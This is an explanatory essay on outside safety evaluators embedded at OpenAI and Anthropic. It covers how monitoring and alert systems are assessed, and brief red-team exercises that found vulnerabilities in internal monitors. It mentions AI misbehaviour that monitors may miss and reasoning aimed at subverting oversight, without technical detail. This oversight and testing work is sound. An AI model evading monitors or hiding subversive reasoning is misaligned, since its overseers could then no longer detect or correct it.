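OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists monitoring systems among the subjects of the work. The details are narrower:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that monitors may have missed. A broader assessment of the monitors themselves has only preliminary agreement, according to the announcement as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
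- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes the question of whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment evaluations, which are separate from its alerts.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

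Mowshowitz points out that none of these assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Such a check would include whether staff answer a page within the time limit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the assessors' team members and can choose which employees they speak to. A company with that control could keep an assessor from speaking to a responder who ignored an alert. But Apollo has the right to explain publicly what limited its work, so readers should learn about at least some of the gaps.

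Anthropic has given METR broader access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Customer data remains off limits, so METR presumably can't check whether alerts about customers' agents were correct. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises a different concern, because Anthropic pays for that work and the two companies already do business together.

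The most direct outside tests of alert systems so far were short exercises. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in March trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and that one METR and one Redwood Research employee did the same with OpenAI's monitoring in October. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Since two or three people could find these weaknesses in a few weeks, it makes sense to repeat such tests after every major change to a monitor.

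A company that uses agents could get much of the same benefit by hiring an outside tester to write the planted violations and choose when to use them. Internal auditors would keep the list of planted violations and make sure nobody was harmed. The tester should also choose which old runs to re-examine, because a company that chooses them itself can leave out runs it doesn't want to discuss.
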